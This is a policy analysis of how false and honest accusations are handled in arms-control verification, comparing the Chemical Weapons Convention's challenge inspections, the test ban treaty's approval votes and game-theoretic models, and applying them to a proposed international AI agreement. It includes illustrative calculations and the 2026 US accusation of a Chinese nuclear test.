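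In this example, a chance of timely detection of about 32 percent is enough to remove the incentive to cheat. A country that cheats can then expect a payoff of 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5, which is no more than it gets from complying. Gan stresses that a country that cheats anyway would still succeed 68 percent of the time. The payoffs are illustrative, and Gan says that no evidence guides some of the values behind them.

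Gan assumes that every finding is true. Suppose instead that there is a 10 percent chance that a false finding restarts the race while both countries are complying. Compliance is then worth 2.35 instead of 2.5, and the chance of detecting a real violation has to rise to about 39 percent to deter cheating. If inspectors tried to reach that figure by lowering their threshold, they would produce more false findings, which would raise the required detection rate again.

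Checking an accusation takes time, and inspectors have less of it as the pause goes on. Computing power continues to grow, so a secret project that starts later catches up sooner. The country that is behind would need 12 months to catch up if it started at the beginning of the pause, but only 5.74 months if it started two years in. Inspectors then have to work faster, which costs more, and after 18.9 months the necessary monitoring costs more than either country would pay. If responding to a finding takes one month, that point comes at 14.8 months, and if it takes two, at 10.9 months. Hearing the accused state's answer would presumably cause a similar delay, so a safeguard against false accusations could shorten how long the agreement lasts.

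Gan's payoffs also show how the consequences of a finding can give a country a motive to make a false accusation. A country would not invent a violation merely to restart the race, because the race is worth 1.0 and cooperation 2.5. But if a finding released the accuser from its own limits while the accused still had to pause, the accuser would be in the same position as a successful cheat, which is worth 3.2. An agreement can remove this motive by ensuring that no finding gives the accuser a head start.

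All these calculations assume that a state gains by cheating if nobody notices. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) disputes this for a race to artificial superintelligence. It describes the race as a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers restraint as long as it trusts the other to do the same. Verification may then mainly need to establish enough initial trust, which grows as the states comply. If this is right, weaker inspections can be enough, but false accusations become more dangerous because they damage the trust that compliance depends on. Governments may disagree about which description fits, and one that expects to control superintelligence safely would probably see a large gain in cheating.

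### The accuser's calculation

In inspection games, an inspector usually decides whether to raise an alarm. Under an AI agreement, a rival state with its own interests may raise it. No published model seems to cover a state's decision whether to accuse another under an AI agreement, so the following calculation is an original illustration with invented figures.

An honest accuser gains *V* = 10 if the judging body upholds the charge. A pretextual accuser knows the charge is false but gains *G* = 20 from making it, whatever the verdict, perhaps through publicity or a look inside a rival's laboratory. Either accuser gets 0 by staying silent.

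Suppose the agreement penalises every charge that the accuser fails to prove. The penalty must exceed 20 to deter the pretextual accuser. An honest accuser that puts its chance of success at *p* then expects 10*p* − 20(1 − *p*), which is positive only if *p* is above two-thirds. A government whose satellite images and informants made it 60 percent sure of a secret training run would therefore not make the accusation.

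Now suppose the body penalises only accusers it believes acted in bad faith, but sometimes misjudges them, so that it penalises 80 percent of bad-faith charges and 10 percent of honest errors. A pretextual accuser expects 20 minus 80 percent of the penalty, so the penalty must exceed 25 to deter it. *ECO/CPO-DAG* (2026), a proposal for holding firms in a supply chain to account, includes a case with the same rule, in which the penalty for lying must exceed the gain divided by the probability of detection. With a penalty of about 25, an honest accuser expects 10*p* − 2.5(1 − *p*), so it will accuse if it is at least 20 percent sure.

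Honest accusers are much freer to speak than before, even though the penalty is larger. This depends on how well the body can tell honest accusers from dishonest ones.

| Bad-faith charges penalised | Honest errors penalised | Penalty must exceed | Honest accuser speaks if at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 20 | 67% sure |
| 50% | 50% | 40 | 67% sure |
| 80% | 40% | 25 | 50% sure |
| 40% | 10% | 50 | 33% sure |
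| 80% | 10% | 25 | 20% sure |

A body that penalises half of all failed charges at random does no better than one that penalises them all. A body that detects only 40 percent of bad-faith charges can do fairly well if it rarely punishes honest errors, but it needs a penalty of 50, which states may refuse to accept.

A low threshold also leads honest accusers to raise false alarms. If a state accuses whenever it is at least 20 percent sure, four out of five of its weakest accusations will be wrong, and each may put an innocent state through an inspection. An agreement might therefore make it easy to ask for clarification and harder to demand access.

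The calculation also assumes that the pretextual accuser is certain the charge is false. An accuser that sees a 30 percent chance that the body will uphold the charge is harder to deter, because it may turn out to be right and escape the penalty. The penalty must then exceed 20 / (0.8 × 0.7), or about 36, which raises the honest accuser's threshold to 26 percent. No penalty for failed accusations will deter, or should deter, a state that has a bad motive but is certain of its charge and can prove it.

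Reducing *G*, the gain from a false charge, would help everyone except the pretextual accuser. If keeping charges confidential at first halved *G* to 10, the necessary penalty would fall to 12.5 and the honest accuser's threshold to 11 percent.

### Recent models of false claims

Several papers from 2026 treat the person making a claim as a strategic player, though none deals with states accusing one another over AI. *Bankruptcy Rules for Strategic Agents* (2026) studies creditors who may claim more than a bankrupt debtor owes them. The court can discourage false claims by demanding evidence, investigating and imposing fines. But because it examines the true and false parts of a claim together, these measures can also make true claims harder to establish. An AI agreement that required detailed technical proof with every accusation would likewise make true accusations harder to establish,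 especially for states without their own satellites or AI laboratories.

*Trustless Provenance Trees* (2026) describes a case in which a false accusation never leaves the accuser better off than staying silent. A user of a blockchain registry, a shared digital record, might accuse its operator of registering something without permission. The operator can then demand a secret key from the user. Producing the key proves that the user made the registration, and refusing lets the operator dismiss the claim.

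This result depends on conclusive evidence, which current methods of monitoring AI rarely provide. It also assumes that an accuser gains nothing from a dismissed claim, though a government may benefit from the publicity, as in the calculation above. Russia took its charges to the Security Council after they were rejected in Geneva. Better technical records would help an accused state clear its name, but they might not stop an accuser that only wants publicity.

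### Inspectors with political aims

In Avenhaus's model, the inspector wants above all to deter violations and loses something whenever it raises a false alarm. These assumptions fit a neutral technical body better than an inspector from a rival state. An inspector that benefited from false alarms would have no reason to keep their rate low, and announcing a rate would not help unless someone else could check that the inspector kept to it. The American and Chinese inspectors in MIRI's draft could benefit from false alarms.

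Giving the decision to several states can reduce this danger. *Collective deterrence as a classification problem* (Aambø, 2026) compares voting rules for an imagined coalition of four states that must decide whether to retaliate against an attack. Under a good rule, the coalition retaliates against real attacks and ignores false alarms. With equal votes and the best threshold, usually two votes out of four, the response rate to real attacks is on average 81 percentage points higher than the response rate to false alarms. If one state decides alone, the average difference is 57 points.

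Aambø assumes that members vote honestly and make their mistakes independently. In Aambø's most favourable case, each member recognises a real attack 85 percent of the time and mistakenly sees one 5 percent of the time. The table applies these figures to findings of violation. Its last two columns extend the model to include a member that votes for political reasons.

| Votes needed out of four | Real violations found, all honest | False findings, all honest | False findings if one member always votes guilty | Real violations found if one member always votes innocent |
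|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99% | 1.4% | 14% | 94% |
| 3 | 89% | 0.05% | 0.7% | 61% |
| 4 | 52% | almost 0 | 0.01% | 0 |

A single hostile member makes false findings ten times as likely under the two-vote rule. Requiring three votes almost removes that danger, but then one ally of a guilty state can prevent many true findings, and under unanimity it can prevent all of them. Barring the accuser and the accused from voting would remove the two most obvious sources of bias, but their allies could still vote. Members that rely on the same intelligence would also repeat one another's mistakes, so the real figures would be worse.

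### Repeated accusations, home audiences and disputed facts

Most of these models describe a single decision, but states deal with one another for decades. Repeated dealings can discourage false accusations, because a government that has often been wrong will find it harder to persuade others, but they can also discourage honest ones. *A Coordination Theory of NHS Whistleblowing Failure* (2026) models how staff in Britain's health service learn from the way managers treated earlier whistleblowers, and become less willing to report with each punishment they see. If an AI agreement penalised one honest accuser by mistake, other states might also keep their suspicions to themselves, which would make the damage larger than a model of a single accusation suggests.

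A leader who gains support at home by confronting a foreign power may also benefit from an accusation that the judging body rejects. The leader might even present the penalty as proof that the body favours the rival. The government's actual loss from a penalty of 25 could then be much smaller than 25, and treaty negotiators have no reliable way to measure the difference.

Disputed facts complicate all of these calculations. One of Avenhaus's models assumes that a thorough inspection at the end of each year reveals any violation with certainty, and that inspectors can always resolve a false alarm. Neither Cuba's complaint nor Russia's ended with such a conclusive finding. Sometimes nobody even knows whom to accuse. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) models a defender that receives uncertain signals about which of several possible attackers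 was responsible and wants to retaliate only against the guilty one. In the model, reducing false alarms strengthens deterrence, but detecting more attacks can weaken it if the attackers are hard to identify. A state that discovered an AI agent in its computer networks could face this problem.

If the truth of accusations stays in dispute, a judging body cannot learn how often its findings are false or which accusers deserve a penalty. It could measure some of its technical errors in advance by staging secret training runs at test sites and asking inspectors to tell them apart from honest runs. But this test would not measure how often the body mistakes an honest accuser for a dishonest one, and an honest accuser's threshold for coming forward depends heavily on that error rate.

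## Inspections a council can stop under the Chemical Weapons Convention

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, any member can demand a challenge inspection of any other, and the inspection goes ahead unless a large majority of the executive council votes to stop it. Under the nuclear test ban treaty, by contrast, an inspection needs the council's approval. The chemical weapons rule lets honest accusers get inspectors in quickly, at some risk of abuse. No state had requested a challenge inspection by 2019, when Greengarden's *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* urged the United States to be the first.

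### From a question to a request

Under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state that suspects another of a violation can start by asking it for an explanation. The other state must reply within ten days, with enough information to settle the doubt and an account of how it does so. The two can keep this exchange private. The accuser can also go through the executive council of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which administers the convention. The council forwards the question within 24 hours and informs all member states of the request, and the other state has ten days to reply. If the answers remain unsatisfactory, the accuser can call for a special session of the council. If 60 days pass without a solution, or the matter is urgent, it can call for a session of all member states.

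Members disagree about whether a state must try all this before it demands an inspection. China, Iran and Russia have argued that it must. The European Union points out that the negotiators changed "shall" to "should, whenever possible" in the sentence about consulting first. Masahiko Asada, a professor of international law, agrees with the European Union in his chapter of Thakur and Haru's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (2006).

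A state that suspects a violation also faces a practical dilemma, which 28 experts discussed at a Washington workshop described in *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker, 2002). Many governments would take an inspection request without prior consultation as an insult, but asking privately first could prompt a guilty state to remove the evidence.

The right to request an inspection covers any place under another member's jurisdiction or control, whether or not that member has declared it. The accused state may not refuse, and there is no limit on the number of requests. In return, the accuser must "refrain from unfounded inspection requests" and stay within the convention's scope. Its request must include:

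- the state that inspectors are to visit and the point of entry, usually an airport
- the size and type of the site
- the suspected violation, the provisions it would breach and "all appropriate information" behind the suspicion
- the name of the observer whom the accuser wants to send

The convention sets no standard of proof for this information. In the workshop's imaginary case, the United States suspected a hostile country of making nerve agents at a chemical complex. A doctor had heard about the weapons from a worker there, an intercepted phone call mentioned shortages of certain chemicals, and infrared images showed unusual activity at night. The participants thought that a request had to justify an investigation but could fall "far short of an air-tight case", and that the accuser need not reveal its sources. This threshold is sensible for an inspection, which is meant to find evidence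 the accuser lacks, but it also makes it easy for a government to exaggerate a weak suspicion.

### Thirty-one votes

The accuser sends its request to the council and to the OPCW's director-general at the same time. The director-general checks that the request is complete and begins preparations. The council has 12 hours to stop the inspection. To do so, three-quarters of all its members, not just of those who vote, must consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the convention's scope. Neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in the decision.

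Three quarters of the council's 41 members is 30.75, so stopping an inspection takes 31 votes. The number of members who must withhold their votes for the inspection to go ahead depends on whether the two states in the dispute sit on the council.

| Council seats held by accuser and accused | Members able to vote | Withheld votes that let the inspection proceed |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 39 | 9 |
| One | 40 | 10 |
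| Neither | 41 | 11 |

An absent or undecided member therefore helps the accuser. If the council fails to meet within 12 hours, the inspection goes ahead. Tucker notes that many council delegates worked in Brussels and might not reach The Hague, or get instructions from home, in time. Asada calls the decision to inspect semi-automatic.

This rule helps an honest accuser with few allies, because the accuser does not need a majority. But it also lets any eleven council members push a request through, whatever its merits. In the workshop's scenario, set in July 2002, the United States, eight of its NATO allies, Japan and South Korea held eleven of the council's seats. If the United States had made an abusive request, its allies could have saved the request by staying away from the vote, even if every other member had voted to stop it.

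If Russia's complaint about Ukrainian laboratories had come under the same rule, the vote would probably not have stopped it either. Fewer than half of the other states at the Geneva meeting publicly rejected the allegations, and stopping an inspection takes a three-quarters majority. Ukraine would have had to admit inspectors during a war, but they might have given it an independent report on its laboratories, which the Geneva meeting could not.

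### Up to five days to prepare

Part X of the Chemical Weapons Convention's Verification Annex, *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, sets the timetable. The hours in the middle of the table run from the inspectors' arrival at the point of entry.

| Deadline | What happens |
|---|---|
| At least 12 hours before arrival | The director-general tells the accused state which site the inspectors will visit |
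| 12 hours | The accused state starts recording the vehicles that leave the site |
| 24 hours | It accepts the accuser's proposed perimeter or suggests another |
| 36 hours | It brings the inspectors to the perimeter, where they can negotiate the boundary for up to 72 hours more |
| 108 hours | It lets them inside |
| Up to 84 hours of inspection | The inspectors work on site, for longer only if the accused state agrees |
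| 72 hours after the team's return | The inspectors submit a preliminary report |
| 20 days after the inspection | The accused state receives a draft of the final report |

A state that uses all the time allowed can have about 120 hours, or five days, between learning the location of an inspection and opening the site. Asada cites arms control experts who thought this delay acceptable because traces of chemical agents survive even thorough cleaning. Incriminating documents are easier to remove, since an employee could drive away with them. Inspectors may check lorries as they leave, but not staff or their private cars. The same deadlines would be a bigger problem in an AI agreement because deleting a model or altering a training log could take minutes, although few operators could empty a large data centre of its chips in five days.

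Once inside, the inspectors negotiate with the accused state over what they may see. The rules for this, called managed access, let a state protect secrets while showing that it complies. The state may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers or allow only one inspector into a room. It may also limit chemical tests to showing whether a banned substance is present. Whenever it withholds something, it must make "every reasonable effort" to show by other means that what it withheld is unrelated to the accusation.

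British officials ran practice inspections at their own government sites and concluded that they could offer some form of access to any building, however sensitive. Participants in Tucker's workshop were less enthusiastic about managed access, which mostly benefits the inspected state and tends to make inspectors suspicious. In the workshop's scenario, the accused country let inspectors into five of a laboratory's 15 rooms, chosen at random. If only one room had contained evidence, they would have had a one-in-three chance of entering it. Some participants thought random selection suited rows of identical storage bunkers better than a laboratory. In an AI inspection, inspectors would find it even harder to accept computers being logged off, because the computers would hold most of the evidence.

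Other rules make it harder for an accuser to use the inspection for spying. Nationals of the accusing and accused states may not serve on the team, whereas MIRI's draft AI agreement relies on American and Chinese inspectors. The team may not collect information clearly unrelated to the accusation. The accuser may send an observer, but the accused state decides how much the observer sees. It can also refuse the observer altogether, though the final report must then record the refusal.

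Restricting an observer to prevent spying can give the accuser a new grievance. In one British exercise, the person playing the observer had secret instructions to gather intelligence, so the hosts confined him to a small room. He then called a press conference and accused them of hiding essential information.

### What an abusive accuser might pay

After the inspection, the council reviews the final report and considers whether anyone broke the convention, whether the request fell within the convention's scope and whether the accuser abused its right to request an inspection. These are separate questions, so the council could in principle confirm a violation and still criticise the accuser. The accuser and the accused state may both take part in this review, although neither could take part in the earlier vote.

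The council might not reach a clear verdict on whether a violation occurred. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires it only to "address any concerns" about compliance. According to Asada, the United States strongly opposed giving the OPCW's political bodies the power to decide whether there had been a violation.

If the council finds abuse, it must examine whether the accuser should bear any of the inspection's costs, but it does not have to charge the accuser anything. Article IX names no other penalty. The possible charge is a weak deterrent for a rich state. The workshop's scenario involved 30 inspectors, and the bill for their flights, hotels and laboratory work would hardly deter a large government that expected to embarrass a rival or see inside its military sites. The same bill could worry a poor state that was unsure of its evidence. Asada thinks the rule may influence some governments'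 decisions, but doubts that it explains American restraint.

### An unused right

In 1992, some people expected at least three or four requests for inspections a year, according to Robert Mathews, an Australian defence scientist who also contributed to Thakur and Haru's book. But the United States, Iran and Cuba all made accusations without requesting an inspection. In 2003 the United States told a conference of members that it believed Iran had stockpiled chemical weapons. Iran also accused the United States of breaking the convention, and Cuba made accusations about the American base at Guantánamo Bay.

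Mathews reports that several states used the convention's clarification procedures to settle their concerns. These quiet inquiries may well have made some inspections unnecessary, but they did not resolve the public dispute between the United States and Iran. By contrast, IDSA's *Challenge Inspection Regime of the CWC*, an article from an Indian defence institute, claims that members did not request inspections or even clarification in the convention's first 16 years, and credits their mutual trust. Yet the article also acknowledges that some members had violated the convention.

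### The case of Douma

Syria joined the convention in 2013. On 7 April 2018, according to Greengarden, a government helicopter dropped a chlorine cylinder on a residential building in Douma, a rebel-held town, killing about 43 people. A week later the United States, Britain and France fired missiles at three Syrian sites, including 76 at the Barzah research centre near Damascus. Greengarden argues that the three countries should have requested a challenge inspection instead. Their choice is some evidence of why states avoid the procedure.

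They may have feared that inspectors would find nothing. The OPCW was already inspecting Barzah under a 2016 council decision, and its two latest visits had found no chemicals on the convention's lists and no sign of a violation. Those visits were not conclusive, because Syria had more than five weeks' notice of the first inspection at Barzah, which did not cover every area, and because chlorine is not on the lists, since it has many lawful uses. But another clean result would have made the missile strike much harder to justify. Years earlier, Asada had described the fear that the public may take a failure to find evidence as proof of innocence. An accuser can ask again, as Greengarden replies, but each clean result would make the next request look more like abuse.

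Great-power protection explains less than it appears to. Russia and China had vetoed sanctions on Syria in the Security Council, but no country has a veto in the OPCW's council. Greengarden counts twelve council members, including the United States, that had condemned Syria's use of chemical weapons and supported the strikes. The United States could not have voted on its own request, but the other eleven could have prevented the council from stopping the inspection by withholding their votes. Russia's protection would have mattered more after an inspection. Even if inspectors had found a weapon, Russia could have vetoed sanctions in the Security Council, which would have made the finding less useful to the accuser.

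Governments also hesitate to reveal their intelligence sources. Participants in Tucker's workshop expected information given to the council to leak. Greengarden thinks this was a minor obstacle in Syria, where thousands of videos showed the effects of chemical attacks. But the videos were not evidence that Barzah had made or stored chemical weapons, so a request to inspect it might still have depended on secret intelligence. The three governments did reveal which sites they suspected when they bombed them, so protecting the locations cannot explain why they made no request afterwards.

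The OPCW also had milder tools than a challenge inspection. It had created a fact-finding mission for Syria in 2014, and on 12 April it sent a team to investigate the Douma attack. In March 2019 the mission reported the use of a toxic chemical containing reactive chlorine. The mission had no mandate to say who was responsible, a task that members later gave to a separate team. Through this mission and its regular visits to Barzah, the OPCW was already doing part of what a challenge inspection would have done, without any government having to make a formal accusation.

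Time may have mattered too. Syria could have stretched the process, from the first notice to the end of the inspection, to 204 hours (eight and a half days) without missing a deadline. The missiles struck seven days after the attack. If the three governments mainly wanted to punish the attack quickly, even a successful inspection would have come too late.

Syria could have retaliated by demanding an inspection in the United States, where the law lets the president refuse one on national security grounds. Asada points out that a refusal would break the convention. Greengarden expects that the council would have stopped a retaliatory request as frivolous, but the voting rule makes that doubtful, because Syria would have needed only about ten members to withhold their votes. Many governments prefer to abstain in such disputes, as most Security Council members did over Russia's complaint in 2022.

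### Whom the rules deter

If the safeguards deterred only abuse, states should have made some honest requests for inspections. The United States appears to have believed its accusations against Iran and Syria, but it did not request an inspection of either. The record therefore offers little evidence that the convention has found the right balance.

The protections for the accused probably did more to discourage honest requests than the rules against abuse did. Under those rules, an accuser was very unlikely to lose the council vote, and the possible bill was small. But several days' warning and covered equipment make it more likely that inspectors will find nothing when the state is guilty, which is the result an honest accuser has most reason to fear. The same reluctance is likely under an AI agreement, which would need similar or perhaps stronger protections because no government will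 open its military computers to a rival without them.

A government can make a pretextual accusation in a speech without providing evidence, meeting a deadline or facing a review of its motives. The Convention's safeguards apply only to governments that request an inspection, so they may have moved political accusations elsewhere without reducing their number. Russia used a formal procedure for its accusations in 2022, but under the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors who could have disproved them.

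Tucker also warned that the longer states left the procedure unused, the more political the first request would become and the more proof others would demand. Several governments have looked for a way to send inspectors without accusing anyone. Britain proposed such inspections in 1989, during the negotiations, but developing countries thought them too similar to challenge inspections and did not want more visits to their factories. South Africa revived the idea in 2000, proposing purely technical visits to clear up uncertainties. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites, has had a comparable power since 1997 in countries that accept it. Its inspectors can visit a site to resolve an inconsistency in a state's reports without alleging a violation.

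Asada suggests that, without amending the convention, a state could start by requesting an inspection of a friendly country over a minor technical question. He admits this would be irregular but thinks the convention's wording allows it. A few such inspections would give the OPCW practice and make later requests less insulting. They would do less to reassure a government that suspects a real violation and fears the inspectors will miss it.

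## Inspections a council must approve under the nuclear test ban treaty

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions. Any member state may request an inspection of another, but at least 30 of the executive council's 51 members must approve it. Council members who miss the vote therefore help the accused, whereas under the Chemical Weapons Convention they help the accuser. The treaty is not yet in force, so no state has used these rules, but an American accusation against China in February 2026 gives some idea of how they might work.

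### What a request must contain

A request may rest on data from the International Monitoring System, a worldwide network of sensors that listen for explosions underground, underwater and in the air and sample the air for radioactivity. It may also rest on a state's national technical means, or on both. The treaty text, published by the CTBTO, the organisation in Vienna that is preparing to administer the treaty, requires the accuser to supply:

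- the estimated place and time of the event, and whether it probably happened underground, underwater or elsewhere
- a map of the area to inspect, which may not exceed 1,000 square kilometres or stretch more than 50 kilometres in any direction
- "all data upon which the request is based"
- the result of any attempt to get an explanation from the accused state, or the reason for not trying
- the name of any observer the accuser wants to send

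The rule on data is stricter than the Chemical Weapons Convention's, which requires only "appropriate" information. A state that detected a test with a spy satellite would have to show the council the satellite's data or leave it out of its case. *Enforcing the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (Chalmers and Wingo, 2024) points out that a state may be unwilling to share such evidence, and that other states may not understand or trust the evidence if they see it.

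The sensor network avoids this problem because every member receives its data. The organisation's data centre also helps any member analyse a signal, normally without charge, so a country with no seismologists can still check a rival's claim. But the staff may not say whether a state has broken the treaty, so members must judge that for themselves.

### Four days to decide

The accuser may first ask the other state for an explanation, which is due within 48 hours. During the negotiations, some governments wanted to make this step compulsory, but others feared that doing so would delay inspectors while evidence faded. Under the compromise, the director-general asks the accused state for an explanation while the council considers the inspection request.

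| Deadline | What happens |
|---|---|
| 6 hours after the request | The director-general sends it to the accused state |
| 24 hours | All members receive it |
| 72 hours after the director-general asks | The accused state gives its explanation |
| 96 hours after the request | The council votes |
| 6 days after the request | Inspectors arrive in the country |
| 72 hours after their arrival | They start work |
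| 25 days after approval | They send the council a progress report |
| 60 days after approval | The inspection ends, unless the council extends it by up to 70 days |

If the director-general and the accused state both use all their time, the explanation arrives after 78 hours, leaving the council 18 hours to study it. *Article IV*, the American government's analysis of the treaty, archived by the Federation of American Scientists, argues that the accused state has a reason to answer sooner, since a prompt and thorough reply might persuade the council that no inspection is necessary.

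This gives an innocent state a chance to clear itself before anyone enters its territory. But every member receives the request within a day, so an accuser that mainly wants publicity will get it even if the council later rejects the request.

### Thirty votes

Abstentions and absences have the same effect as votes against, so 22 members can block an inspection without anyone voting no. The accuser and the accused may take part in the council's discussion "without voting". According to the American analysis, this rule is for states that have no seat on the council. If it also applies to council members, and the accuser and the accused are both members, only 49 members can vote and 20 can block an inspection.

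The council's seats are divided among six regions. The three largest groups are Africa (ten seats), North America and Western Europe (ten), and Latin America and the Caribbean (nine), which together hold 29 seats, one short of the 30 votes required. An accuser therefore needs votes from at least four regions, and no military alliance could approve an inspection on its own. The three smallest groups (Eastern Europe, the Middle East and South Asia, and the group that includes China, Japan and Australia) hold the other 22 seats, just enough to block any request if they acted together.

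An inspection continues after the 25-day progress report unless 26 council members vote to end it. Drilling for radioactive samples and extending the inspection beyond 60 days each require 26 votes in favour.

### How the negotiators reached thirty

Diplomats in Geneva called the two main options "red light", where an inspection would go ahead unless the council stopped it, and "green light", where it would need the council's approval. *A Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1997), a report by the British disarmament institute ACRONYM, describes how the two sides reached a compromise.

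The United States and most Western governments wanted inspectors to arrive before evidence disappeared. China, India, Pakistan, Russia, Israel and several non-aligned countries were more worried about political harassment and spying on their military sites. They wanted two-thirds or three-quarters of the council to approve each inspection.

China and Pakistan did not want national intelligence to count as evidence at all, because only a few rich states could collect it and because a treaty that accepted it might legitimise espionage. Pakistan's foreign minister said such information could be "subjective, selective and unreliable". The United States replied that a cheat could work out what a known network of sensors would miss and plan a test accordingly, but could not do the same with secret American capabilities. The United States also had a domestic reason for its position. Officials in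 Washington had hinted that the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies would not vouch for the treaty before the Senate unless it clearly allowed them to use their own information.

Some governments tried to tie the voting rule to the evidence behind a request. Australia, building on a French idea, proposed a red-light rule for requests based on the shared network and a green-light rule for requests based on national intelligence alone. Iran proposed the voting rule most favorable to the accuser but would have required requests to be based only on the shared network. The table applies each proposal to a council of 51, although some drafts had councils of a different size.

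| Rule | Members needed to stop an inspection | An absent member helps |
|---|---|---|
| Iran: goes ahead unless three-quarters object | 39 | The accuser |
| Australia, shared evidence: goes ahead unless two-thirds object | 34 | The accuser |
| American preference: goes ahead unless a majority objects | 26 | The accuser |
| Chairman's draft, May 1996: a majority must approve | 26 | The accused |
| Final treaty: 30 must approve | 22 | The accused |
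| Australia, national intelligence only: two-thirds must approve | 18 | The accused |
| Strictest demand of China's side: three-quarters must approve | 13 | The accused |

Jaap Ramaker, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the talks, put the simple majority into his drafts of May and June 1996. The Americans disliked it but indicated that they could accept it. China said it could not sign a treaty with that rule. Britain, France and Russia were willing to go up to three-fifths, and after talks with China in early August the United States accepted 30 votes, halfway between the 26 of a simple majority and the 34 of a two-thirds majority.

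China dropped its objection to the use of national intelligence, and the treaty accepts information from national technical means if a state obtained it in line with international law. Russia took this condition to exclude spying. ACRONYM expected the council to find data from the shared network more convincing, so the voting rule might limit the use of national intelligence even though the treaty permits it.

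Australia's idea still deserves attention because it set a higher approval threshold for inspections based on evidence that other states could not check. The final treaty requires 30 votes whether the accuser has a clear signal from the shared network or only a satellite image and its own interpretation.

### Penalties for a frivolous or abusive request

If the council rejects a request because it is frivolous or abusive, or ends an inspection for that reason, it must consider penalties. It can:

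- charge the accuser for the preparations
- suspend the accuser's right to request inspections for a time
- suspend its right to sit on the council for a time

The council can impose these penalties without asking the conference of all members. The possible suspensions make the rules tougher than those of the Chemical Weapons Convention. A major power that could easily pay the bill might still care a good deal about losing its council seat, because it could no longer vote on inspections of its allies.

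A request that fails to get 30 votes is not automatically an abuse. The treaty sets no special majority for penalties, so the council's usual rule for matters of substance would presumably apply, and 34 members would have to agree. This protects honest accusers, because 22 doubtful members can block a request but are too few to punish the state that made it. However, a dishonest accuser would also escape any penalty if 18 members backed it.

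Suspending a state's right to request inspections has a drawback for everyone else too. If the suspended state later detected a real explosion, it would have to persuade another government to request an inspection.

### A blocked honest request or an approved abusive one

The council could err by blocking an honest request or by approving an abusive one. The 30-vote rule makes the second error unlikely. Russia's complaint about Ukrainian laboratories would have failed under this rule, because only eight of the 87 uninvolved states in Geneva supported even Russia's use of the procedure.

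The Geneva meeting also suggests how easily an honest request could fail. Of those 87 states, 37 either took no side or left no public statement. If the same share of a 51-member council stayed neutral, about 22 members would not approve the request, and it would fail even if every other member supported it.

A calculation with invented figures shows which accusers the rule hurts. Suppose the accuser and the accused both have council seats but do not vote, which leaves 49 voting members. Twelve are firm allies of the accused and never approve the inspection. The accuser's firm allies always approve it, and the remaining members decide independently of one another.

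| Accuser's firm allies | Undecided members | Chance that each undecided member approves | Chance that the inspection goes ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 17 | 70% (strong evidence that all can check) | 90% |
| 20 | 17 | 50% (evidence partly secret) | 31% |
| 20 | 17 | 20% (weak evidence) | Under 0.1% |
| 10 | 27 | 70% (strong evidence that all can check) | 41% |

The 30-vote rule stops nearly all weak accusations from the accuser with 20 allies. If blocking an inspection instead took three-quarters of the council, as under the Chemical Weapons Convention, all of that accuser's requests would go ahead, because blocking would take 39 votes and at most 29 members would object. But the 30-vote rule also stops most requests that depend on secret evidence, and an accuser with few allies usually fails even when its evidence is strong. Real governments often vote in blocs, so actual results would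 be less predictable than these.

Chalmers and Wingo quote a warning from the US National Academy of Sciences that the council might demand so much evidence that no inspection ever takes place. Wrongly rejecting a request is also harder to correct than wrongly approving one. The council can end an abusive inspection after 25 days, and inspectors must start with their least intrusive methods, which limits what a spy could learn before then. If the council rejects an honest request, preparations stop. The accuser could presumably try again with better evidence, but some traces of the explosion would fade while it gathered that evidence.

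This may be an acceptable trade for a test ban. The sensors keep working whatever the council decides, and a nuclear power probably gains little from one very small explosion. Chalmers and Wingo suggest that such a test might confirm that an old warhead design still works, while significant advances in design might require larger tests that the sensors are more likely to detect. The trade looks worse for an AI agreement. No shared network of sensors monitors the world's data centres, so an honest accuser would often depend on secret intelligence. And if a single hidden training run could be catastrophic, as the MIRI draft contends, blocking one honest request could do far more harm than admitting inspectors several times for bad reasons.

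### The accusation against China

On 6 February 2026, Thomas DiNanno, an American under secretary of state, told a disarmament conference in Geneva that China had secretly tested nuclear weapons. *Nuclear Weapons Test Monitor Finds No Evidence for US Claim* quotes him as saying that China conducted a "yield-producing nuclear test on June 22, 2020". DiNanno said China had also prepared for tests with yields in the hundreds of tons and had muffled its explosions by setting them off in large cavities. Opponents of a test ban raised this technique, called decoupling, decades ago.

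The CTBTO (2026) responded the same day. Its executive secretary, Robert Floyd, said the network had recorded nothing on that date with the characteristics of a nuclear test, and that more detailed analysis had not changed this conclusion. He added that the network can detect nuclear explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more. His statement therefore did not rule out a smaller explosion.

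China called the accusation "completely groundless". Its foreign ministry said the United States was inventing pretexts to resume nuclear testing, and according to NDTV the Chinese embassy in Washington spoke of political manipulation. This suspicion has some support, since Arms Control Today's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* notes that DiNanno brought up President Trump's announcement about nuclear testing immediately before he described the alleged Chinese tests. But even if the United States wanted to resume testing, that would not show that China had not tested.

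On 17 February, Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, added that a station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event about 450 miles away, at China's Lop Nur test site. He saw "very little possibility" that it was anything but a single explosion, according to NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026). The station, PS23, belongs to the international network, as Al Arabiya's *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test* (2026) notes, so specialists outside the American government could examine the signal.

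Monitoring organisations were less certain than Yeaw. Ben Dando of NORSAR, a Norwegian institute that watches for nuclear tests, told NPR that the pattern of seismic waves was consistent with an explosion. But the signal was weak and came from only one station, and he thought a natural event was still possible. In a second statement, the CTBTO (2026) said its network had detected two very small events 12 seconds apart, both far below the 500-tonne level. The CTBTO could not confidently identify their cause from this data alone.

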